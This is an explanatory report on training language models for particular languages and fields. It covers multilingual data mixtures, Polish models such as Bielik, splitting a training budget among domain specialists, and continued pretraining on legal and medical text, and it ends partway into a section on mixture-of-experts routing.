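*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict *ATLAS*, which came out in the same month, October 2025. The team, at the Swiss university EPFL, trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. English always made up 40 billion of those tokens, and the other 60 billion came from a growing number of languages, up to 400. The table gives the loss on English under two rules for dividing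 the 60 billion.

| Languages | Natural shares | Flattened shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Adding 375 languages made no difference to English loss when each language's share of the training text matched its share of the collection. When the shares were flattened to give rare languages more text, English loss rose by about 1%.

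The two rules treat rare languages very differently. Both draw on FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), by Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, lists 64 billion tokens of Swedish in the collection and only 75 million of Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia. With natural shares, a model trains on over 850 times as much Swedish as Northern Sámi. The flattening that Foroutan and colleagues used would reduce the ratio to about eight. In the mixtures behind the *ATLAS* law, every language had the same share.

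This explains how both results can be true. The last languages added in the EPFL experiment had so little text that the model had hardly anything new to learn, and the team did not cut any English text to make room for them. The *ATLAS* law describes a model that has to learn every language equally well. When the EPFL team moved towards that situation by making the languages' shares of the training text more equal, a mild curse of multilinguality appeared. It affected the other languages more than English, with losses up to about 0.1 higher at 400 languages than at 25. Foroutan and colleagues blame the low quality of much of the text in rare languages, as well as the model's limited capacity.

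The EPFL experiment also does not show that an English-only model would have no advantage, because its smallest mixture already had 25 languages and English had the same 40 billion tokens throughout. Loss is also an incomplete measure of English performance. At 25 languages, the two rules for setting language shares gave almost the same loss on English, but the model with natural shares scored 50% on English benchmarks and the other model scored 43%.

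Another of the team's experiments is more relevant to building a model for a single language such as Greek. The researchers kept 90 billion tokens in 29 other languages and added English until it made up 60% of the total. The loss on the other languages hardly changed. When they instead fixed the total, so that English displaced other text, that loss began to rise once English passed about 40%. The training data for a specialised model can therefore include a good deal of English, which programmers need for their instructions, as long as it doesn't replace text in the target language.

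### Starting from scratch or adapting a general model

Longpre and colleagues also used models with 2 billion parameters to compare training from scratch in one language with continued pretraining of a general model. Their general model had been trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, with 5% of the text in English and at most about 1.4% in any other language.

At first the adapted model was well ahead, because it started with some ability in the language. The model trained from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and then overtook it. The researchers offer no firm explanation for the differences between languages. The comparison excludes the trillion tokens that the general model had already been trained on.

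Few languages have that much text. FineWeb-2 has 64 billion tokens of Swedish, which is less than half of the lowest crossover point. It has 61 billion tokens of Persian, 55 billion of Finnish, 16 billion of Estonian and 4 billion of Icelandic. Earlier research suggests that training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much fresh text. If so, Swedish would count as almost 260 billion tokens and Finnish as almost 220 billion, both within the range of crossover points. Estonian would count as only 66 billion, still below that range.

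In the *ATLAS* experiments, the computation needed for training from scratch to catch up with adapting a general model grew with the number of parameters to the power 1.65. This implies that a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch would need very roughly 330 to 640 billion tokens to catch up. Adapting a general model is therefore the better choice for most languages. Training from scratch makes sense mainly for very small models or for the few languages with hundreds of billions of tokens.

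A national project can often find text that FineWeb-2 lacks. The Bielik project collected 429 million Polish documents, including court rulings, parliamentary debates and scientific papers. FineWeb-2 has about 60 million documents in Swedish.

### Grammar needs few parameters

Glocker and colleagues, at Linköping University in Sweden, tested how well very small models perform when adapted to single languages. They first trained a model with 180 million parameters on English and computer code, then continued its pretraining separately in each of twelve languages, from Swedish and Persian to Zulu and Northern Sámi. They also made versions with 572 million parameters by copying a small model's parameters into a larger one, so that the larger one started with the same abilities.

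The grammar test used pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as a noun in the right or the wrong case. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. On most of the twelve languages, even the 180-million-parameter models matched or beat the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, general models from Google and Alibaba that are about 22 times as large. Persian was an exception, where the small model beat only the general models with up to a billion parameters.

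Size made little difference to the adapted models' grammar scores. It mattered more for predicting whole paragraphs, where the 572-million-parameter versions were clearly better. The smallest models also predicted paragraphs less well than the 4-billion-parameter general models in Swedish and in all three Indo-Iranian languages (Persian, Pashto and Kurdish).

The team also trained models on all twelve languages together. These usually had worse grammar than single-language models of the same size, which is consistent with the curse of multilinguality. But Northern Sámi, the language with the least text, did better with joint training, and so did several other rare languages on long passages in the larger models.

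These results are impressive for models small enough to run on a phone, but grammar and prediction are a small part of what people want from a language model. The study doesn't test reasoning, none of the models had learned to follow instructions, and all of the general models were better at English.

### Polish models against general ones

Bielik does follow instructions, and its makers have compared it with many other models. In *Bielik 11B v3*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) describe adapting Mistral 7B, a general model from the French company Mistral, to save time and computing resources. They duplicated some of its layers to enlarge it to 11 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on 1.1 trillion tokens in 32 languages. Polish made up 54% of the documents and English 21%. They then finetuned the model on 20 million instructions and dialogues.

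The table uses figures from Ociepa and colleagues to compare Bielik with PLLuM, another Polish model family, and Qwen2.5, a somewhat larger general model. The scores for idioms and trick questions are average ratings, on which the best model in the comparison reached about 4. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test in Polish | Bielik 11B v3 | PLLuM 12B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
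| Idioms and set phrases | 3.96 | 3.46 | 3.37 |
| School and professional exams, with much local knowledge | 69.0 | 60.6 | 58.9 |
| Medical specialist exams | 50.2 | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.1 | – | 87.6 |
| Trick questions and logical paradoxes | 3.19 | 2.90 | 3.34 |

Bielik is clearly better than the general model on language and local knowledge. It is level with the general model on medicine, where most of the knowledge is international, and behind on comprehension and reasoning. This is roughly the expected result if a model learns about Polish and Poland from Polish text, but gets better at reasoning from training in any language.

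Bielik scores 65.9 on a leaderboard that combines many Polish language tasks, six points above Qwen2.5 (59.9). Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, however, which favours Bielik in this comparison. Bielik's lead over the newer Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, which both score 62.2, is 3.7 points.

Polish finetuning may also explain more of the lead than Polish pretraining does. On the same leaderboard, Bielik overtook the general model Qwen2.5 14B only after instruction finetuning. Before that stage, Bielik scored 55.2 and Qwen scored 62.7. Polish pretraining had still helped, since the original Mistral 7B scored only 38.8.

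Adapting a model to one language doesn't always improve it. Some versions of PLLuM are Meta's Llama models adapted to Polish. On a test of implied meaning and trick questions, Llama-PLLuM 8B averaged 2.92, slightly below the 3.01 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 3.53, while Llama 3 70B scored 3.78. These results come from the makers of a competing model, but they fit the general pattern that adaptation can't replace good finetuning.

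The two Polish model families, Bielik and PLLuM, do best against much larger models on local knowledge. The table compares them with leading general models, the newest from late 2025, on a benchmark of 600 questions about Polish history, geography, traditions, art, grammar and vocabulary.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.8% |
| Bielik 11B v3 | 71.8% |
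| Kimi K2 Thinking (a trillion parameters) | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion parameters) | 71.0% |
| PLLuM 12B | 69.7% |

Bielik, with 11 billion parameters, equalled a model with a trillion, which is a striking success for specialisation. But Gemini, which newer models have since replaced at the frontier, made only about a seventh as many mistakes as Bielik. A narrow model's knowledge of Poland is therefore no advantage to an organisation that can send its text to Google, but it is to people who want to run a model on their own hardware. Bielik's makers sized it to fit on an ordinary 24-gigabyte graphics card.

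### What adaptation does to other languages

Sailor2, a family of models for 13 South-East Asian languages, extends Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 61 languages. Most of these aren't South-East Asian, so the averages mainly show how specialisation affected its performance in other languages.

Sailor2 8B recalled facts better than Qwen2.5 7B, answering 40.3% of the factual questions correctly compared with 36.0%. It did slightly worse on general exam questions (28.3% against 29.8%) and hard science questions (26.6% against 28.1%). The largest decline was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, the closest of these tasks to pure reasoning, where the score dropped from 67.2% to 54.7%. Even in English, Sailor2 scored almost five points lower on that task.

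The larger version, Sailor2 20B, lost much less performance, scoring 73.4% on the same reasoning task compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it is consistent with the finding that interference between languages matters most in small models.

### Tokenisers, licences and sovereignty

A national model can be worth having even if it isn't more accurate. Its tokeniser can make it considerably cheaper to run by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, because a model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whatever its length.

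In *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on the preamble of the Polish constitution and its official English translation. The text is short and rather formal, so the exact ratios will differ for other texts.

| Tokeniser | Entries in vocabulary | Tokens for Polish text | Tokens for English text |
|---|---|---|---|
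| Mistral 7B, kept in Bielik v3 | about 32,000 | 747 | 408 |
| APT4, designed for Polish | 32,000 | 375 | 631 |
| Qwen3 | about 152,000 | 625 | 373 |
| Gemma 3 | about 262,000 | 510 | 383 |

With the Polish tokeniser, a model uses half as many tokens for the same Polish text, so it can write Polish about twice as fast and fit twice as much into its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The general tokenisers with far larger vocabularies use 36% to 67% more tokens than the Polish one. They also take up more memory, much of it for tokens that a Polish user will rarely need. But on English, the Polish tokeniser uses over 50% more tokens than Mistral's.

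Changing the tokeniser of a trained model is difficult because the model has learned internal representations only for its old tokens. Ociepa and colleagues built a starting representation for each new token from old tokens with similar meanings. For the first 4 billion tokens of training, they updated only the parts of the model nearest its input and output, so that the rest wouldn't lose what it had learned. They then trained the whole model on another 16 billion tokens.

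Afterwards the model was slightly worse in Polish and much worse in some other languages. Its score on the Polish leaderboard fell from 65.9 to 64.1, and on Polish exam questions from 69.0 to 64.2. Its average on exam questions in 20 European languages fell from 64.8 to 53.9. In English it lost only about one point on a set of general benchmarks. For someone who works in Polish and English, doubling the speed in Polish may well be worth losing a few points. The team had originally kept Mistral's tokeniser in Bielik v3 because that model was meant to support more than 30 languages.

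Ociepa and colleagues released the versions with the Polish tokeniser under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, whereas the PLLuM 12B model in the comparisons is for non-commercial use only. They left websites out of Bielik's training data if the owners had reserved their rights against text mining, and they promise to remove material from future versions if an owner objects later.

Some researchers also see national models as a matter of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run important technology without depending on foreign companies. *Making Bielik LLM Reason (Better)* (2026) cites Sułkowski and Ulatowska's comparison of Bielik and PLLuM, which treats the two models this way. Bielik gives Poland only part of that independence. A Polish organisation can run the model on its own machines and train it further, but Bielik's developers needed a French company's general model to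 build it.

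## When does the same training budget buy more as specialists than as one general model?

A company that needs a language model for several fields can spend its whole training budget on one general model, or it can stop the general training partway, copy the model, and spend the rest of the budget turning each copy into a specialist. Researchers at Apple found that the second plan gives better results when the budget is large for the size of the model, although the company then has to store every copy. An organisation with a single field must also decide when in training to introduce its own text, and experiments on this in music, chemistry, law and medicine have given mixed results.

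### One model, then sixteen copies

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted a large public collection of web text into 16 domains of about equal size. A small existing model converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its content, and a clustering algorithm used these numbers to group the passages, so nobody chose or named the domains in advance. The researchers trained one model on text from all 16 domains, made 16 copies of it, and trained each copy further on a single domain.

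After that, the copies work separately. A simple program compares the opening of each new text with the centre of each domain and sends the text to the copy for the nearest domain. Using only the first 32 tokens (one or two sentences), it picks the same domain as it would from the whole document 88% of the time.

If the shared stage uses D tokens and each of the K copies then trains on D′ tokens, the whole project uses D + K × D′ tokens. Choosing D is difficult because a token in the shared stage can help all 16 domains, while a token in the second stage helps only one, though it may help that domain more.

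### The break-even condition

Suppose the model has had D tokens of shared training and the budget has room for a few more, δ of them. If shared training continues, the average loss over the domains falls by δ × s, where s is the improvement from one shared token. If the model splits now, each copy gets only δ/K tokens, and the loss on its domain falls by (δ/K) × p, where p is the improvement from one token of that domain's own text. Splitting is better if

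p > K × s

With 16 domains, specialists are the better use of the budget only if a token of domain text lowers that domain's loss more than 16 times as much as a shared token does. Seto and colleagues write the break-even point as K × ∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′, where K is the number of domains, L is the loss, and D and D′ are the numbers of shared and domain tokens.

The factor of 16 is easier to meet than it looks, because only about one token in 16 in the shared stage comes from any given domain. If the other 15 had no effect on the model's performance in that domain, a shared token would be worth a sixteenth of a domain token on average, and the two plans would tie. More shared training is therefore better when learning transfers between domains, and splitting is better when the domains interfere with each other. Transfer should dominate early on, when almost any text teaches a model grammar and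 common words. Later, the model has learned most of what the domains have in common, and the remaining details compete for its parameters.

An experiment with invented phone books isolates that competition. The researchers trained tiny models, with 12.9 million parameters, to memorise two books, each with 80,000 random names and numbers. When the books were identical, training one model on both throughout was always better. When the books had half their entries in common, or none, accuracy was highest if the shared stage took 20% to 40% of a limited training budget. With a longer shared stage, accuracy fell towards zero because one model could not hold both books. With twice the budget, models that split at the start also memorised everything.

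The results on real text were much the same. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on each of three pairs of domains from the web collection. More shared training lowered the loss for the most similar pair but mostly raised it for the other two.

To predict the best moment to split, Seto and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law:

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A/(D_k^a + c·D^b) + B/N^κ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of shared tokens and D_k the number of tokens from domain k alone. The third term treats shared text as a weaker substitute for domain text. The new term, E_Δ, is an extra loss that remains however long the shared training lasts, because the model has to fit every domain into its parameters. It shrinks as the model grows and as it trains on more text from its one domain. This term represents the freed capacity that advocates of narrow models hope for. The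 researchers fitted the law to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and it predicted the losses of models with 2.7 billion to within about 0.012 on average.

Under the fitted law, the break-even point comes later for larger models because they take longer to run out of capacity. A developer with a lot of budget left does better to keep training the shared model past that point before splitting it, since every copy benefits from a better starting model. As the total budget grows, the best shared stage uses more tokens but a smaller fraction of the total.

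### What the specialists gained

At 1.3 billion parameters and a total of 120, 240 or 360 billion training tokens, specialists with no shared training did much worse than a single general model. Specialists that split off after about 40 billion shared tokens matched it, and those that split off later beat it. Very small models needed less shared training. At 125 million parameters and the largest budgets, specialists trained separately from the start beat the single model, which is consistent with the phone-book results.

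For their main test, the researchers gave five projects the same training computation. The scores are averages over eight question sets on science, common sense and general knowledge. The memory figures assume two bytes per parameter.

| | Average score | Parameters to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.3-billion model | 62.3% | 1.3 billion | 2.6 GB |
| Sixteen 1.3-billion specialists | 64.3% | 20.8 billion | 42 GB |
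| One 2.7-billion model | 64.2% | 2.7 billion | 5.4 GB |
| Sixteen 2.7-billion specialists | 65.6% | 43.2 billion | 86 GB |
| One 6.7-billion model | 65.1% | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB |

Splitting the training budget among specialists added about 2 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters and 1.5 points for models with 2.7 billion. Only one specialist runs on each question, so the smaller specialists match a general model that does twice as much arithmetic per token, and the larger ones beat a model that does two and a half times as much.

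That second win, by 0.6 points, is close to a draw. It comes from two tests, difficult school science questions and yes-or-no questions about a passage, where the specialists led by more than 3 points each. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was ahead on four of the eight tests, including by 2 points on a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to.

The benefit is clearer on specialised text. The smaller specialists began as copies of one model trained on 340 billion tokens, and each then trained on just under 24 billion more. Their perplexity averaged about 9% lower than that of a single model trained on 720 billion tokens: 16% lower on court opinions, 10% on scientific papers from arXiv, 9% on code from GitHub, 8% on medical papers and 4% on mathematics problems. The specialists trained on clusters of web pages, so they were not tailored to these five collections.

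Seto and colleagues also estimate that, at large budgets and with model size held fixed, a single model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the split models. A developer with that much computation would normally train a larger model instead, and the split models' advantage over larger models is much smaller, as the table shows.

Split training has practical advantages that the scores don't measure. Training one large model requires many processors in constant communication, but the specialist copies can be trained without exchanging anything. In the 1.3-billion project, only 47% of the budget had to go to the shared stage, which needs that communication. An organisation could also keep private documents out of the shared stage and use them only to train its own copy.

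### Sixteen times the memory

The specialists need less computation per token but much more memory. Together, the sixteen 2.7-billion-parameter models take up more than six times as much space as the 6.7-billion-parameter model they narrowly outperform.

Someone with one kind of work doesn't need all sixteen copies. Seto and colleagues tested this by keeping only the two copies whose domains were most common in a task's training questions. With the 1.3-billion-parameter models, this lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and covering all the tasks took seven different copies. Keeping the same two copies for every task lowered scores by 2 to 3 points. The losses were smallest after a long shared training stage, since the copies then had more in common.

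A lawyer could therefore keep only the copy that handles court opinions, which takes no more memory than a general model of its size and predicts legal text noticeably better. The programmer with the 16-gigabyte laptop was asking for this kind of model. But a developer who wanted only that copy would have no reason to stop at 24 billion tokens of legal text. Seto and colleagues advise training a single-domain model on that domain for as long as there is data.

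For a provider with plenty of memory, the natural alternative to specialists is a mixture-of-experts model, which also stores many parameters and uses few of them for each token. A fair comparison for sixteen 2.7-billion-parameter specialists would be a model with about 43 billion parameters in total and 2.7 billion active. The paper does not make this comparison. Its appendix instead splits a small mixture-of-experts model, with 3.8 billion parameters in total and 0.7 billion active, into 16 copies. Perplexity fell in every domain, by about 2% on average, but it fell by 12% in one domain and by an average of only about 1.4% in the other fifteen. The 16 copies again had 16 times as many parameters as the model they were compared with, so a single mixture-of-experts model with the same memory might do as well as the specialists or better.

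### Adding the specialist text from the beginning

Many organisations work in one field and have a modest private archive, perhaps a few hundred million tokens of contracts or clinical notes. They usually download a general model and finetune it on that archive. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues for mixing the archive into pretraining from the start, then finetuning on it as usual. DatologyAI sells data curation for model training, so it stands to gain if more organisations pretrain their own models.

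The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, 1% to 5% of those tokens came from a specialised collection of about 300 million tokens, and the rest was general text. At 5%, the collection is repeated about 33 times. They then finetuned every model on the collection, including those pretrained only on general text, until the loss on unseen text from the same field stopped falling. The last column below shows how much of the gap to a general model with 3 billion parameters the smaller model closed.

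| Collection | Reduction in loss | Pretraining tokens needed for the same loss | Gap to the 3-billion model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

On proofs, the small model beat one three times its size. DatologyAI describes this in its summary as winning "by 33%", which is misleading because the 33% is a fraction of a small gap. If a 1.5% reduction in loss covers 133% of the gap between the smaller and larger general models, the larger one was only about 1.1% better to begin with, so extra parameters did little for proofs. In chemistry, the same arithmetic gives a gap of about 3.5%, and early mixing was a poor substitute for size.

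The early start helps because it delays memorisation. During finetuning a model trains only on the archive, and after about five passes its loss on unseen text begins to rise. During pretraining the archive is a small part of each batch, and the general text around it keeps the model from memorising. A model that had already made 33 passes over the music collection still overfitted less in finetuning than a general model training on it for the first time.

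DatologyAI's researchers describe the loss on unseen domain text during pretraining as the sum of two parts:

L = (A/T^a + C) + G·T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens. The part in brackets is the loss on the archive's training text, which keeps falling. The last term is the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on unseen text, which keeps growing. A larger share of domain text speeds up both changes, so the best share depends on how long the training lasts. For music, the best share was 10% in runs shorter than 30 billion tokens and 2% in runs longer than 240 billion. Using runs with at most 5% domain text, the researchers correctly predicted that results with a 10% share would start getting worse at about 70 billion tokens.

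Early mixing also reduced forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model trains on new text. A general model starts finetuning with a high loss on the new field, so its parameters must change a lot, which damages its earlier abilities. A model already trained on some text from the field needs smaller changes. The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old general text into the finetuning data. Even when the researchers made 10% or 20% of that data general text, models without early exposure had a higher loss on music than models with it.

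However, the experiment compares the specialist with a weak baseline. The 3-billion model was trained on the same 200 billion tokens, whereas an organisation today can download models of that size trained on many trillions. DatologyAI's results show that an organisation already planning to pretrain a model does better to include the archive early, but they don't show that pretraining a small model beats finetuning a good public one.

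### Law and accounting in Portuguese

Organisations that want more than finetuning but can't afford to train a model from scratch can continue pretraining an existing one. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training should use only text from the organisation's own field. They collected 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text and used classifiers to pick out 8.4 billion tokens each on law, medicine and accounting. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, either once through the whole collection or seven times through one of the subsets, using the same amount of computation.

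At every size, the specialised models gave higher probabilities to the correct answers in Brazil's professional exams for their field than the models trained on the whole collection did. The researchers had expected this benefit to shrink as models grew, because a large model has room for every subject, but it didn't. They also checked whether the classifiers had simply picked out better-written pages. That should have helped the specialised models in other subjects too, but on those exams the models trained on the whole collection did better.

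The compute advantage of legal training appears to grow with model size, from 1.6 times at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.3 times at 14 billion. These ratios compare how soon each model reached its own best score, rather than the same score. The general models peaked at about 54 billion tokens at both sizes, close to the end of the run, and might have improved further. The small legal model peaked after 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes over its text, and the large one after 12.6 billion, or one and a half passes. Malaquias Junior and colleagues take the large model's earlier peak as a sign that large models learn a field more efficiently, but it could equally mean that the large model began to memorise sooner.

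Stopping training early has a benefit in either case. At the larger sizes, the specialised models did better than the generally trained ones even on English general-knowledge questions, probably because their shorter training overwrote less of Qwen's existing knowledge.

The same group had already encountered forgetting in *Juru* (2024), where Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues trained an earlier Portuguese model on 1.9 billion tokens from reputable legal sources. The model improved at law but got worse in other subjects. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer Portuguese model whose developers continued pretraining on general and legal text together.

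### A publisher's own model

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, ran a much more expensive project of the same type. In August 2026 it launched a model called Thomson, built on Alibaba's general model Qwen 3.5. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* puts the total training cost at $40 million over three months. Thomson Reuters hired DatologyAI to help choose 200 billion tokens from a pool of 19 trillion. About a third were the publisher's own documents and similar professional material, a third were synthetic examples of professional tasks, and the rest was general text.

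DatologyAI reports that this stage raised scores by 5% on legal tests and 2.5% on general ones, using less than 1% as many tokens as the base model's pretraining. The rise on general tests suggests that the general third of the mixture prevented forgetting. Thomson Reuters (2026) has so far used less than a tenth of its content for training.

The chief executive of Thomson Reuters says that its specialised model, Thomson, matched the newest frontier models on various kinds of work in the first tests, but this is the company's own assessment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026), the company's legal assistant will use Thomson only where it has an advantage and other companies' frontier models for the remaining tasks.

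### Sounding like a doctor

Exam scores may not reflect changes in how a model writes. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked both while training eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical text. They tested each model at 18 points during training. Before each test, they blended its parameters with the original model's, which preserved its ability to follow instructions. They found no serious forgetting on general tests.

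Another language model compared the adapted models' answers with those of the original models. Its preference for the adapted answers reached 90% of its final level after a median of 1.7 billion training tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took a median of 3.5 billion to do the same. With so few models, the difference falls just short of statistical significance, but more detailed ratings were consistent with it. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving to the end. A briefly adapted model can therefore sound more like a doctor without knowing much more medicine, and a customer who only reads sample answers may not notice.

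Doll and colleagues also compared adapted models with larger general ones. On the judge's scale, where 0.5 is a tie, adaptation raised Qwen2.5 7B's score against the unadapted 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46. The adapted 7B model is therefore a reasonable choice for a hospital whose machines can't hold the larger one. The 3-billion version's score against the 7-billion one rose only from 0.07 to 0.16. Adaptation improved the newer Qwen3 models less than the Qwen2.5 models, and the judge rated Qwen3 8B slightly worse after adaptation than before.

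The gain per unit of computation fell steeply with model size. For Qwen2.5, it dropped from 63 percentage points of preference per 10²⁰ operations at half a billion parameters to 5 at 7 billion. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters and so needs about 14 times as many operations for each token, which accounts for the whole drop. Per token of medical text, it gained about as much as the smaller one. The result therefore need not contradict the Portuguese study, in which size did not weaken the case for specialising.

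An earlier paper from the same group, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), reports that adapting Qwen2.5 7B made its win rate against a general model with 24 billion parameters about 3.5 times as high. It also reports that, as side effects, the adapted models sometimes mixed languages within an answer and gave longer answers.

### Medical models that did worse

A model finetuned on medical data can be worse at interpreting medical terms than the general model it came from. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version finetuned on medical data. The general model chose the right definition of a term in a patient's notes 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. On judging whether a word was being used as jargon, the general model scored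 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

The second difference is statistically solid, and its cause is clear from the errors. Of the 368 cases that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary uses that it misclassified as jargon. It was also overconfident in both tasks. Keng and Sun found that the two models held their knowledge of jargon in largely the same internal components, but the finetuned one relied too heavily on a few of them. Turning those components down closed the gap, so finetuning had distorted how the model used its knowledge without erasing it. This result comes from one finetuned model, and a different dataset might have produced a better one.

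*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison of 18 medical and general models that interpret both images and text. The tests used X-rays, skin photographs, eye scans and other images. Used as downloaded, the medical models were about 7 percentage points better at answering questions about images. They were also about 4 points better at diagnosis, but that difference could be due to chance.

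After the researchers trained a small add-on for each general model on images from the task, the general models overtook the unmodified medical ones. They led by about 9 points on questions and by 18 points on diagnosis, where a score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A hospital with some labelled images may therefore do better by adapting a general model than by downloading a medical one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the medical models, since only the general models had the extra training. When Zhong and colleagues adapted both kinds, they used types of image that were rare or absent in the medical models' earlier training, and the general models led by 5 or 6 points. None of the study's main comparisons includes a medical model adapted to a kind of X-ray it had already been trained on, where specialisation would probably help most.

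### Conditions that predict a gain

A specialist has more to add in a field far from ordinary web text, because a general model will have read less relevant material. DatologyAI's researchers tested this with translation from English to Japanese, varying how much Japanese the model read in pretraining. Adding translated sentences early lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. By this standard, Python is probably a poor candidate for a specialist because so much Python code is public.

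Distance is hard to measure in advance, though. Several standard measures of text similarity worked well for Japanese but failed to rank music, proofs and chemistry correctly. One of them ranked written music as closest to web text, although music gained most from early mixing. The only reliable measure was how high a general model's loss remained after finetuning on the field.

Even when a field is far from the general pretraining data, mixing its text in early gives a lasting benefit only if there is enough of it. With 300 million tokens of music, the benefit lasted through the longest runs. With 30 million or 3 million, early mixing helped less or became harmful as pretraining went on, because the model had trained on the same pieces too many times. Adding the music only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better for the 30-million-token collection, but the 3-million-token collection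 was too small even for that. New programming languages such as MoonBit may well have the same shortage of text.

The benefit of specialising can grow or shrink with model size, depending on whether domain text or model capacity is scarce. Seto and colleagues had plenty of text for every domain, so their specialists gained mainly from not having to use capacity on other domains, which matters less in larger models. DatologyAI's researchers had little domain text, and their gains came from preventing memorisation. Larger models are more prone to memorisation, and the gains grew as model size increased from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. Scarce domain text is therefore a reason to introduce it early in training, even in a large model, while plentiful text mostly favours small specialists.

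Whether the training cost is worth paying depends on how much the model will be used. Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model costs far more than finetuning a 3-billion-parameter one that someone else has pretrained, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. DatologyAI's researchers put the break-even at about a trillion served tokens. A simple count of operations puts it at about 300 billion, so the figure depends on the cost assumptions. The comparison also holds only if the small model is good enough, which was true for proofs but not for chemistry.

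A programmer who uses a million tokens a day would take more than 2,700 years to use a trillion, while a service with 100,000 such users would take ten days. Thomson Reuters seems to have considered volume when choosing the first use for its model, Thomson. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) reports that Thomson starts as the default model for Tabular Analysis, a tool that law firms use to review documents in bulk.

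## Why is there no Python expert to take out of a mixture-of-experts model?

A programmer who is short of memory can't download a mixture-of-experts model, keep its Python expert and delete the rest, because the model has no single Python expert. "Experts" is the developers' name for the model's alternative subnetworks. Nobody assigns them subjects, and training determines which tokens each one processes. The model uses some experts more than others for Python code, but there are thousands of these, they also process plenty of other text, and they rely on parts of the model that are used for every subject.

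### One token through one layer

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model that Alibaba Cloud promotes for coding, is a typical example. It has 40 layers, each with 256 experts and a router, the small network that chooses among them (Chen and Yao, 2026, *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*).

The model represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, called its hidden state, which each layer updates. A layer starts with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the word "import" can then have a different hidden state in a Python file than in an article about trade.

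The router then compares the hidden state with a list of numbers it has learned for each expert, which gives 256 scores. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and selects the eight experts with the highest. Only those eight process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher probabilities, and then adds the output of one shared expert that processes every token:

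y = Σ w_i E_i(x) + g E_shared(x), where w_i = p_i / Σ p_j

Here x is the hidden state, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and p_i is the probability the router assigned to that expert. Both sums run over the eight selected experts, so their weights w_i add up to 1. The factor g, which also depends on the token, scales the output of the shared expert. The layer adds y to the hidden state and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 256 experts.

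The router spreads its probability across many experts. On Wikipedia articles, the highest-scoring expert gets an average probability of only 4.6%, and the top eight together get 18.2%. But the choice of experts still strongly affects the model's performance. When Chen and Yao made the router pick eight experts at random, the model's perplexity on Python code rose from 2.59 to 18.69. When they kept the router's choice but gave all eight experts equal weight, it rose only to 3.11. This shows that the experts do different things, but not that they divide the work by subject.

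### Why Python can't be a single expert

Each token uses eight experts in each of 40 layers, or 320 of the model's 10,240 experts. The next token may use a largely different set. Each expert has about 3.1 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the total, so a single expert is unlikely to hold everything the model knows about Python.

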